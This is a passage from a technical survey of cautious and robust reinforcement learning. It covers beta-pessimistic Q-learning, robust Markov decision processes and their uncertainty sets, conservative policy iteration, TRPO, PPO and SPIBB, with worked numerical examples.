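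In the second test the agent explored by sometimes taking a random action, and Q̂-learning found a risky path very close to the edge. The rule's equation explains why it was too cautious in the first test and not cautious enough in the second. The minimum covers the outcomes of the action the agent takes. If exploration makes the agent step down off the edge, the loss lowers the estimate for "down". The estimate for "right" does not change, because the rule calculates it using the best action at the next square.

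Law does not say whether moves still had random outcomes in the second test. If they had, Q̂-learning should eventually have become as pessimistic as before. Exploration was therefore probably the only cause of falls, as it is in the ordinary cliff walk. If so, the two tests support Gaskett's main point well, because guarding against bad outcomes did not protect the agent from its own bad actions.

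The results for Gaskett's own algorithm are less encouraging. At β = 0.5 it was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although its agent reached the goal in some cases and the Q̂-learning agent did not. Law gives no success rates, so the improvement could be small. Gaskett had criticized the worst-case criterion as appropriate only for adversarial games, but a β of 0.5 evidently did not remove this problem.

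### Why a β of one half is so severe

A single choice shows how little pessimism the agent needs. Suppose it can move to a square at the edge of a cliff or to an inner square. At the edge, the best next action is worth 9 and the worst is worth −100. At the inner square, the best is worth 8 and the worst 7. If these four values stay fixed, then

value of the edge square = 9(1 − β) − 100β = 9 − 109β

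value of the inner square = 8(1 − β) + 7β = 8 − β

At β = 0 the agent prefers the edge, by 9 to 8. At β = 0.1 the edge is worth −1.9 and the inner square 7.9. The two values are equal at β = 1/108, just under 0.01, and above that the agent prefers the inner square. The edge offers 1 point more if the agent keeps control, but the gap between its best and worst actions is 108 points wider than the inner square's. If the worst action at the edge were worth −1,000, the preference would switch at β = 1/1,008.

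A β of 0.5 is therefore more than fifty times as large as this choice requires. It also does more damage in a long task than in the example, which holds the values of the next actions fixed. In a long task, those values already include pessimism about later steps, and the update adds more at every step.

The chance of keeping control for ten steps in a row is (1 − β)¹⁰, which is 0.90 at β = 0.01 but only about 0.001 at β = 0.5. A weight of one half is halfway between optimism and pessimism in a single decision under the Hurwicz criterion, but over ten steps it leaves the agent's intended route with about a thousandth of the total weight.

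On a longer ledge, this can be enough to make the agent jump. Suppose the goal is eleven steps away and worth 20 points, and the agent loses 1 point with each step. From every square, the agent can also step off the ledge, which loses it 100 points and ends the attempt. There is no discounting, and every move works as intended. The agent is now choosing its first step, so it could lose control at any of the other ten.

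| β | Chance of keeping control for ten steps | Value of setting out | Value of stepping off at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −100 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | −1.9 | −100 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | −65.0 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −101.9 | −100 |

At β = 0.5 the agent expects to fall after only a step or two, so it steps off at once to avoid the penalty for walking. It would keep going only if it were within six steps of the goal. The ledge itself isn't random, so the whole effect comes from the agent's pessimism about its own actions. This may be why β = 0.5 looked so much like Q̂-learning on Gaskett's cliff, although the two rules take their minimum over different things.

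The table also shows what an agent loses through caution when it has no alternative route. If it could stay where it was and score 0, even a β of 0.01 would make it give up a trip that is worth 9 points to an agent in full control.

### How to choose β

The Hurwicz criterion treats its weight as an attitude, which no experiment can show to be wrong. Designers can base β on evidence if they treat it as a probability. For example, if one in 500 commands in a robot's records failed, a β of 0.002 is high enough even if every failure produces the worst possible action. A lower value is enough if failures produce random actions. On the edge of the grid, only one random move in four leads over the cliff, so β could be about a quarter of the failure rate.

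The right value of β also depends on how often the agent makes a decision. With β = 0.01, a robot that makes ten decisions a second learns as if it will lose control about once every ten seconds. At twenty decisions a second, the same β implies a loss of control about once every five seconds, so an engineer has to roughly halve β to keep the same level of caution.

Even a well-measured β describes only brief, unrelated failures. In the update, the agent's chance of having control at each step doesn't depend on what happened at the last one. But when a motor jams for three seconds, a failure at one step makes failure at the next almost certain. The designer could add "motor jammed" to the state and use a higher β there, but Gaskett's rule has only one β for all states.

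A constant β is also a poor fit when some places are more dangerous than others. A wheeled robot is more likely to skid on wet tiles than on carpet. With a β suited to carpet, it will take too much risk on the tiles, and with a β suited to tiles, it may avoid a good route across the carpet. Replacing β with a fixed function β(s′) of the next state would not affect the argument for a unique solution, but the designer would then need to know many values instead of one.

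Later researchers have made pessimism adjustable, though mostly to solve a different problem, the tendency of Q-learning to overestimate values. *ADDQ* (2025) combines Q-learning with double Q-learning, a variant that uses two sets of estimates to reduce this bias. The weight given to each method can differ from one part of the task to another. The algorithm learns the distribution of returns as well as their average, and uses it to find where correction is necessary. *ADDQ* includes a proof of convergence and experiments on small tables of values, Atari games and simulated robots.

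Cetin and Celiktutan, in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, also let the degree of pessimism change. Their algorithm learns a penalty during training by estimating the bias in its targets and trying to minimize that bias.

Neither method gives a designer a way to set Gaskett's β. When an agent overestimates a value, the training data will show returns lower than it predicted, but the data may contain no evidence of a future loss of control. If a robot's motors work perfectly throughout training, its predictions can be accurate for a robot in full control but far too high for one whose motors have begun to wear out. In that case the designer has to get β from another source, such as the failure records of older machines.

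### Objections and the limits of a small grid

Law objects to building caution into the action values, because a conservative update may produce an overly pessimistic policy and hides the true long-term value of each action. Law therefore leaves the values alone and changes how the agent explores. Each action gets a risk score based on how unpredictable its outcomes are and how poor its average immediate reward is. The agent combines this score with the action's ordinary value when it decides what to try. In experiments on two cliff grids, this could give better performance during learning than several standard ways of exploring.

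As with Sarsa's detour in the cliff walk, the strength of the objection depends on whether the danger ends with training. A robot with an unreliable motor can still lose control after training, so its learned values should not assume full control.

Gaskett's rule is also harder to apply beyond a grid. With four moves, an agent can find the worst one by comparing four numbers. A robot arm can apply any torque within a range, so it needs to search that range for both the best and the worst action. The worst might be a violent swing at full power that no ordinary fault would cause. Widening the range of torques can reduce the lowest value further, even if the motor is no less reliable. Gaskett's earlier robots had continuous actions, but the cliff experiment did not.

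The experiment therefore supports the diagnosis of the problem more than the proposed solution. It shows that a rule can be extremely pessimistic about outcomes and still fail to account for the agent's own slips. The only intermediate value of β in Law's account is 0.5, which would make the ledge worse than an immediate fall. A fair test of the compromise would include values near 0.01 and measure how often the agent fell when it lost control and how many points it gave up when it stayed in control.

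### Where the method belongs

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández group Gaskett with Heger under worst-case criteria for "inherent uncertainty", meaning the randomness of the system itself. They define this class by a minimum over the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that can occur under a policy. Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning does not fit that definition, though Heger's Q̂-learning does.

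When β is between 0 and 1, the rule takes a weighted sum instead of a full minimum, and the survey itself calls it a compromise. Even at β = 1, the survey's definition gives the wrong answer. On the ledge where every move works as intended, a policy of always walking to the goal can produce only one trajectory, which never leaves the ledge. The policy's worst-case return is therefore 10 by the survey's definition, but Gaskett's rule gives −100.

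The survey's other worst-case class, "parameter uncertainty", covers models whose transition probabilities are not known exactly. This class is closer to Gaskett's problem in one respect, since a designer could describe a failing motor as a change in which state each command leads to. But Gaskett argued that uncertainty about future actions should be treated separately from uncertainty about transitions, and the survey has no class for uncertainty about actions.

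An engineer using the survey to find a method that protects against random outcomes could reasonably pick β-pessimistic Q-learning, since it appears in the same list as Q̂-learning. But the agent would value the gamble that gains 3 points or loses 1 at 1 point, however high the engineer set β.

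## Planning when the model itself may be wrong, 1973 to 2026

Research on uncertain transition probabilities is older than Q-learning. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, considered a planner who does not know exactly how likely each action is to lead to each state. A Bayesian planner gives every possible model a probability and maximises the average return over them. A game-theoretic planner assumes either the worst model (max-min) or the best (max-max), without giving the models probabilities. Satia and Lave used the max-min and max-max policies to put lower and upper bounds on the Bayesian planner's return.

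The max-min version became the robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The minimum is over models, so the planner still averages over chance outcomes.

Suppose that action A yields 100 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while action B always yields 80. If the true probability of success may be lower than 0.9 by up to δ, A is worth 100(0.9 − δ) under the worst model. This is 85 when δ = 0.05, so the agent chooses A, and 70 when δ = 0.2, so it chooses B. The choice switches at δ = 0.1. Q̂-learning would choose B once A had failed, however unlikely that failure was, but in a robust MDP a rare event determines the choice only if the uncertainty set is very wide.

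With δ = 0.2, if the nominal model is right, the cautious agent earns 10 points less per decision than the average of 90 it would have earned from A. If the true probability is 0.7, it earns 10 points more than it would have from A. The max-min criterion does not depend on which case is more likely.

### The robust Bellman equation

Satia and Lave evaluated a policy by picking a model, computing the policy's values under it, finding the worst model for those values, and repeating until the values stopped changing. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, journal version 2005), Iyengar objected that they had not shown that this procedure converges. Satia and Lave also required the uncertainty set to be a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities, but did not explain how to obtain one from data.

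*Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) showed that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. The paper also showed that the problem is tractable when the uncertainty set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

Iyengar and a second team, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, then turned the idea into a practical method. Nilim and El Ghaoui published a short account, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, before their main paper, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both teams give each state-action pair its own set 𝒫(s,a) of possible next-state distributions. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust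 Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum over p. If 𝒫(s,a) contains a single distribution, the two equations are the same. If it contains every distribution over the outcomes that can follow action a, the minimizing distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome, which gives Heger's equation for Q̂-learning.

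A planner can solve the equation by robust value iteration, which starts from any set of values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The values converge to a unique solution for the same reason as in Gaskett's rule. Nilim and El Ghaoui also proved that the result is the same whether the planner commits first, the adversary commits first, or they take turns.

Every update now contains a small optimisation problem for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because for suitable sets the theoretical amount of computation grows only by a logarithmic factor. In Iyengar's timings, however, robust value iteration took a little under twice as long as the ordinary kind on random problems with 500 states. With 2,000 states it took 650 seconds instead of 136, although Iyengar had not yet optimised the code.

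Iyengar also measured how much caution reduces reward, using random stopping tasks in which the planner decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or accept a penalty to continue. When the uncertainty sets had a 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy under the nominal model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why caution reduced reward fairly little. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, and random tasks may not resemble real ones.

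### Why the worst model must be free to vary by state

The robust Bellman equation depends on a property called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the distribution for each state-action pair without restricting its choice for any other pair. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a slightly broader version, s-rectangularity, in terms of mixing models. If a model takes its distributions for some states from one model in the set and those for the remaining states from another, it must also be in the set.

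Consider a two-step task in which the adversary chooses p₀ for the first step and p₁ for the second. The worst expected return is

min over p₀ and p₁ of E_p₀[ r₀ + γ E_p₁[r₁] ]

If p₁ can take any value in its set whatever p₀ is, the planner can move the second minimum inside the first average:

min over p₀ of E_p₀[ r₀ + γ min over p₁ of E_p₁[r₁] ]

The planner can now find the worst second step, store its value and use that value to find the worst first step. This method of working backwards from later values to earlier ones is called dynamic programming. If the choices are linked, however, the p₀ that does the most harm at the first step may rule out the p₁ that does the most harm at the second, in which case the stored value would be too low.

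Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green and later reveals its exact colour. A bet that earns 90 points if the ball is red is worth 30 points whatever the proportions of blue and green, because 30 of the 90 balls are red.

A planner with a rectangular set treats the two announcements as separate transitions. For the first, the worst urn has 60 green balls, so the ball is not green with probability 1/3. For the second, the worst urn has 60 blue balls, so a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two gives 1/9, and the planner values the bet at 10 points. But no urn can hold both 60 green balls and 60 blue ones. The same inconsistency arises in practice when one unknown cause, such as the age of a machine or the weight of its load,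 affects many transitions.

Rectangularity also allows the adversary to make a different choice each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may change before a driver comes back to a junction, but less so for a data network, where events move much faster. Iyengar proved that the most harmful response to a stationary policy, which uses the same rule at all times, is itself constant, so this freedom does not affect the policy's worst-case value.

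This result does not cover the urn, because the urn's two transitions start from different states. It also leaves out agents that learn from experience. If the true model is fixed, such an agent can work out which model it faces and adapt, so a stationary policy is not the best one. The robust Bellman equation does not account for this learning.

### What happens without full independence

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied two wider classes of set. An s-rectangular set keeps the states independent but can link the actions within a state. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 0.9 in the nominal model, and the adversary can subtract a total of 0.2 from the two probabilities. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary subtracts the full 0.2 from that action, and the chance of success falls to 0.7. If the agent chooses between them with a fair coin, the chance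 is 0.8 however the adversary divides the 0.2. With an (s,a)-rectangular set that allows a loss of 0.2 for each action, the chance would be 0.7 either way.

Dynamic programming still works with s-rectangular sets, but the best policy may have to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors. For general sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard. The best policy for general sets may also have to be random and depend on the whole history of states and actions.

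These results are less favourable than Bagnell and colleagues' finding about convex sets suggests. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) note in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that the problem remains NP-hard for general convex sets. The findings differ because Bagnell and colleagues' models were rectangular. According to Iyengar, they used a separate convex set for each state-action pair, which gave the models the necessary independence.

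Planning can be hard even when the uncertainty set is small. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy can be NP-hard with only two candidate models. The result applies when the policy chooses actions based on the current state alone and an adversary picks one model for the whole task. If the policy may choose actions at random, an algorithm that improves it in small steps can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

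Goyal and Grand-Clement tried to keep some links between states while keeping the problem tractable. In their model, each next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, called factors. The adversary chooses each factor independently, but changing one affects every transition that uses it. They gave an efficient algorithm for this model, and in their experiments the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal returns than policies for an s-rectangular set.

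The links between states may not be the reason for the improvement. Suppose that two states share a single next-state distribution w, and that rewards do not depend on the next state. The same w is then worst for both states, because it leads most often to low-value states. An adversary that could choose w separately for each state would make the same choice twice, so the link does not restrain it. This reasoning extends to any number of factors, so the gains must come from differences in the size or shape of the two sets that Goyal and Grand-Clement compared.

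Grand-Clément (2024) reached a similar conclusion in general form in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Rectangular sets of the two kinds above are the only ones that work with dynamic programming for every reward function. Other sets, including the factor model, work only when rewards do not depend on the next state, and they assess a policy in essentially the same way as rectangular sets. A designer who wants to rule out the impossible urn must therefore give up the robust Bellman equation or accept restrictions on the task.

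The more practical progress has been in speed. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents algorithms that solve common s-rectangular problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software. They are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

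Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution within a certain radius of the nominal distribution p̂. The choice of distance measure determines which errors the agent guards against.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of δ, the adversary can move up to δ of probability from the best outcomes to the worst, as in the example of A and B. It can move probability to any state, including states the nominal model never reaches.

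Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures change by the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

D(p‖p̂) = Σ_s′ p(s′) ln[ p(s′) / p̂(s′) ]

The adversary can double the probability of a rare outcome with only a small increase in KL divergence, but the divergence becomes infinite if it gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. A KL set therefore excludes every model that allows such an outcome.

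The radius of a KL set can be chosen from data. Iyengar shows that if p̂ comes from n observations of a state-action pair, the true distribution lies within a radius of c/(2n) with roughly 95 per cent confidence. Here c is the 95 per cent point of the chi-square distribution, which is 3.84 for two outcomes and grows with the number of outcomes. Iyengar also gives a total variation set that contains the whole KL set. If the KL set has radius t, measured with natural logarithms, the total variation set has radius √(t/2).

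The table applies both sets to action A, assuming that 90 per cent of its trials succeeded. Action B is still worth 80.

| Trials of A | KL radius | Worst value of A, KL set | Worst value of A, total variation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.096 | 74.7 | 68.1 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 80.8 | 76.1 |
| 200 | 0.0096 | 85.6 | 83.1 |

With the KL set, the agent prefers A after about 44 trials. With the simpler but looser total variation set, it needs about 97. The 95 per cent level applies to only one state-action pair. If a task has 100 pairs with independent data, the chance that all 100 sets contain the truth is less than 1 per cent, so a designer who wants to be confident in the whole model needs wider sets.

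Suppose instead that A has succeeded in all of its 20 trials. The nominal probability of failure is then zero, and no KL set of the kind above includes a model in which A can fail, however large the radius. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe a variant that swaps the two distributions, using D(p̂‖p), so that the set contains every model under which the recorded data are sufficiently probable. At the same radius of 0.096, this set includes failure probabilities of up to 9 per cent, so the agent can prepare for a failure it has never seen.

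Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability moves. Moving a probability of 0.1 by ten metres counts the same as moving all the probability by one metre. This suits physical quantities, since a robot that expects to stop at a mark is more likely to miss by a centimetre than by a metre. Total variation and KL divergence treat the two misses alike if the model gives them the same probability. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) uses a stricter version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any part of the probability may move, so a limit under one metre rules out even a rare metre-long miss.

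A designer who uses Wasserstein distance has to decide how far apart any two states are. The radius is also harder to set from data. When each outcome consists of d numbers, with d greater than two, the typical distance between a sample of n outcomes and the true distribution can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). With six numbers, halving the radius could take 64 times as much data.

Decker and Sester (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning for Finite Ambiguity Sets*, choose the radius of a Wasserstein set according to the alternatives they want to include. In their example, an agent bets on the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the nominal model is a fair coin. The set needs a radius of 1 to include a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a radius of 2 to include one that does so 30 per cent of the time. But the set extends equally in all directions, so a designer who suspects only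 a bias towards heads must also protect against a bias towards tails. Decker and Sester avoid this by listing the possible models individually.

### Estimating the worst case from ordinary samples

A planner has an explicit nominal model, so it can search through an uncertainty set. A learning agent has only samples from the nominal environment, which may be a simulator or a record of past behaviour. It gets no samples from the worst model, so it has to infer that model's behaviour from nominal transitions.

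For a KL set with radius t, Iyengar's analysis turns the search over distributions into a search for a single number λ:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln E_p̂[ e^(−V/λ) ] − λt }

The average on the right uses only the nominal distribution p̂, so the agent can estimate it from samples. The exponential gives more weight to next states with low values, and a smaller λ strengthens this effect.

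But ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate after every transition, and one sample is not enough here. With only one next state s′, the expression in braces becomes V(s′) − λt. Its maximum is V(s′), at λ = 0, which is the ordinary Q-learning value with no added caution. An agent needs several samples of the same state and action to see that the results vary. A simulator can supply them, but a fixed record may contain only one.

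A contamination set avoids this difficulty. It assumes that the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − β and that the adversary chooses it with probability β. The target is then

r + γ [ (1 − β) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + β min_x max_a′ Q(x,a′) ]

where x ranges over all states. One sample of s′ is enough because the formula is a plain weighted average. It looks much like Gaskett's target, but the minimum is over states and not over the agent's next actions. The agent expects that it may land somewhere bad and then act well, whereas Gaskett's agent expects that it may act badly wherever it lands.

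Zhang, Zain and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, showed that an agent can learn a robust policy without an exact estimate of the worst case. A lower bound is sufficient, provided that it is not too low. In a total variation set with radius δ, the adversary can reduce the average value by at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. The agent can therefore subtract this amount from each sample and use

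V(s′) − δ (max V − min V)

For action A, the samples are worth 100 or 0 and the penalty is 100δ. The average after the penalty is 90 − 100δ, which is exactly the worst-case value. For an action that leads to states of middling value, the penalty is larger than necessary, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this may make the policy more conservative.

Their algorithm also subtracts a penalty for thin data, like the one Kumar and colleagues use. This penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, but the penalty for a wrong model does not, because more data from the nominal environment cannot show how a different environment will behave.

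Decker and Sester's algorithm works from a list of known models instead. At each step it calculates the expected target under every model, picks the model with the lowest one, draws the next state from that model and makes an ordinary Q-learning update. The estimates converge to the robust values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of models. The agent needs a simulator for each model because it samples from whichever one is worst at that step.

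### How much data robust learning needs

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many samples their algorithm needs to come within a given distance of the best robust policy, and found that the number is close to the theoretical minimum. Robust algorithms that first build a complete model of the environment need a comparable number. Similar algorithms without robustness do too, so in principle robustness adds little to the data an agent needs.

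The result requires the uncertainty set to be (s,a)-rectangular, and the analysis covers sets defined by a distance based on a norm, such as total variation. The record must also include the states and actions that the best robust policy would visit. This is a weaker requirement than data on every state and action, but a cautious policy may take routes that the data collectors had no reason to try. If the record is a single long run, it must come from a fixed policy that keeps returning to all the states it can reach.

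An agent that learns by direct interaction with the nominal environment learns only about the states it reaches there, but the worst model may lead elsewhere. For example, a warehouse robot might train on a dry floor, where it never slides into the loading bay. A total variation set allows such a slide, but the robot cannot estimate the value of being in the loading bay because it has never been there. A KL set excludes the slide, so it offers no protection against it. More training on the dry floor does not help in either case. The designer has to start the robot in the loading bay, assume a value for it, or vary the floor during training, as designers of randomised simulators do.

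van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, use an uncertainty set to make direct interaction faster instead of making the final policy more cautious. Before learning begins, their agent computes a lower bound on each action value from the worst model in the set and an upper bound from the best. During learning it can skip any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

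If A's probability of success is between 0.85 and 0.95, for example, A is worth at least 85 and the agent never has to try B. If the probability is between 0.7 and 1, A could be worth anything from 70 to 100, and the agent has to find out. Van Hulst and colleagues proved that Q-learning with this kind of exploration still finds the best policy for the true environment. The proof assumes that the set contains the true model and that the agent visits every state again and again. In a simulation study, the bounds sped up learning significantly.

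The final policy gives up no reward for caution, because the agent uses the pessimistic values only to decide what to explore. But the policy has no protection if the environment changes after training. If the set of models leaves out the true one, the agent may skip the best action and never discover the mistake.

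## Limiting how far each update changes the policy, 2002 to 2026

A robust planner guards against mistakes in its model of the environment. An agent that learns from experience can also do badly in an unchanging environment if it updates its policy using faulty value estimates. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, limits this damage by mixing only a little of each new policy into the old one.

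### Why a greedy step can backfire

An agent's estimates are usually most accurate in the states that its current policy visits often, but a greedy policy may take it to other states. Suppose a warehouse robot starts each trip by choosing between the main aisle and a side passage, and its old policy takes the passage on 1 per cent of trips. The passage is worth 1 point more than the aisle if the robot then follows the old policy. The greedy policy therefore takes the passage, but the robot has so little data from there that it misjudges the next decision and loses 20 points.

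The advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much its expected return exceeds the current policy's average in the same state. The greedy policy seems better than the old policy when judged over the states that the old policy visits. It gains 0.99 points at the start and loses 20 points on only 1 per cent of trips, for a net gain of 0.79. In use, however, the greedy policy enters the passage on every trip, so it earns 19.01 points less than the old policy.

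Kakade and Langford proved that the change in return depends on the old policy's advantages averaged over the states that the new policy visits, but the agent's data come from the states that the old policy visits. To keep these states similar, they used the mixture (1 − m)π + mπ′ of the old policy π and the greedy policy π′, with a small weight m. In the warehouse, the mixture changes the return by 0.79m − 19.8m². The gain is proportional to m because a single choice from π′ is enough to earn it. The loss grows with m² because it usually requires two such choices on the same trip, one to enter the passage and one to make the mistake. Any weight below about 4 per cent improves the policy, and the best weight is 2 per cent.

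### The improvement bound

Kakade and Langford's bound has the same shape for every MDP. They multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that the expected return J lies between zero and the largest reward R. The bound is then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ m/(1 − γ) × [ 𝔸 − 2Δ × mγ/(1 − γ(1 − m)) ]

Here 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ over the states the old policy visits, and Δ is the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. The factor m/(1 − γ) turns a gain per choice into a gain over the whole future. The fraction mγ/(1 − γ(1 − m)) is the discounted share of time after the agent's first choice from π′. After that choice, the agent may be in unfamiliar states, where π′ could lose Δ instead of gaining it, a difference of 2Δ.

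With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, Kakade and Langford's recommended weight is (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, or 0.0025. The agent follows the new policy in one choice out of 400, and the return rises by at least 𝔸²/8R, or 0.00125. For a full greedy step with Δ = 0.2, the bound only guarantees that the return falls by no more than 2.6. This is not useful, because the return cannot fall by more than 1.

Since every update raises the return by some minimum amount and the return cannot exceed R, the algorithm has to stop. If it can find the best available advantage to within τ, it stops after at most 72R²/τ² updates, regardless of the number of states. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 updates.

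The quality of the final policy depends on which states the agent learns in. Kakade and Langford assume that the designer can restart the agent in a wide spread of states. Without such restarts, the agent may never see the states that matter. In their example, the states form a line, and two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With fifty states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach it. Restarts are easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real machine.

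### From mixtures to trust regions

A mixture is awkward to use with neural networks, because after a thousand updates the agent has to keep a thousand earlier networks and choose among them at random. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies. They replaced the mixing weight with D, the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state:

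J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [ 4γΔ/(1 − γ)² ] × D²

In this version, J is the ordinary discounted return and Δ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. L is the return the agent would predict if it assumed that the new policy visited the same states as the old one. Since D² is never larger than the KL divergence between the two policies, the largest KL divergence in any state can replace D².

The right-hand side equals the true return when the policy does not change. An update that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the true return by at least as much. This argument assumes the agent knows every advantage exactly.

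The penalty is also too severe for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the multiplier is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.001 gives a penalty of 39.6 points. The practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises L within a "trust region", the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ. An average is easier to measure than a maximum over all states, but it lets the policy change greatly in a state that the agent rarely visits, such as the warehouse passage.

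Schulman and colleagues found that limiting the average divergence worked about as well as limiting the maximum. TRPO learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and to play Atari games from screen images, and its policies tended to improve steadily even though the algorithm departs from the theory. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied part of the missing theory by bounding how much worse an update can make the policy when only the average divergence is limited. The bound depends on δ and allows some loss at each step.

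### Clipping the probability ratio

TRPO is fairly complicated, and it does not work with networks in which the policy and the value estimate share parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, that needs only ordinary gradient steps. For each action in a batch of experience, the agent computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

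min [ ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A ]

where clip moves any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearest end of it. The range comes from a clip setting of 0.2. The table shows the effect on four actions.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
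| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the ratio |

In the top two rows, the policy has moved far in a helpful direction and the clipped term is constant, so moving further gains nothing. In the bottom two rows, the policy has moved in a harmful direction, and the gradient pulls it back. The minimum is taken over two estimates of the same gain, not over different outcomes, opponents or models, so it adds no caution about the environment.

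Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio outside the range, but the ratio can still leave it. All actions share one network, so a gradient step for one action can push another action's ratio past 1.2.

Schulman and colleagues compared several ways to limit policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. A penalty on KL divergence scored at most 0.72 with a fixed weight and 0.74 with an adaptive weight, which doubles when the policy changes too much and halves when it changes too little. With no limit, the score was −0.39, largely because of one task where the trained policy did much worse than a random one.

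These results are strong evidence for limiting each update in some way, but weaker evidence for clipping in particular. Clipping at 0.3 scored 0.70, below the best KL penalty, and with three runs per task, chance could have affected the scores. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30, but a rival algorithm called ACER had the best final performance in 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

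In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object that cautious updates don't fix the underlying problem, which is faulty value estimates. They argue that the guarantees for conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state and action. This is true of TRPO's proof, but the 2002 paper on conservative policy iteration requires only a small average error over the visited states.

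Eshwar and colleagues' own method takes full greedy steps but changes how the agent estimates values. It raises each new estimate f as far as possible without exceeding the Bellman target that f implies, and never lets f fall below the previous estimate. If the initial estimate is also no higher than its own Bellman target, the policy's true return never falls below f, though it may drop from one step to the next. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, versions with neural networks matched or beat the methods they were compared with, including PPO. These versions replace the strict conditions with penalties, so the proof does not fully apply to them.

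### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

PPO and TRPO collect new experience after each update, which exposes mistakes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent learning from a fixed dataset never gets this correction, so optimism about unfamiliar actions, which helps other agents explore, becomes harmful.

One solution is to keep the old policy where data are scarce. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, assume that the agent knows the baseline, the policy that collected the data. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the state's remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the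 threshold.

Suppose the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and there is too little data on the last two. Those two keep their probabilities, and the better of the first two gets the remaining 0.7. A looser variant lets the agent reduce the probability of poorly known actions but not increase it, so the fourth action's probability can fall to zero if it looks bad.

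The algorithm also works as a form of Q-learning, with the target

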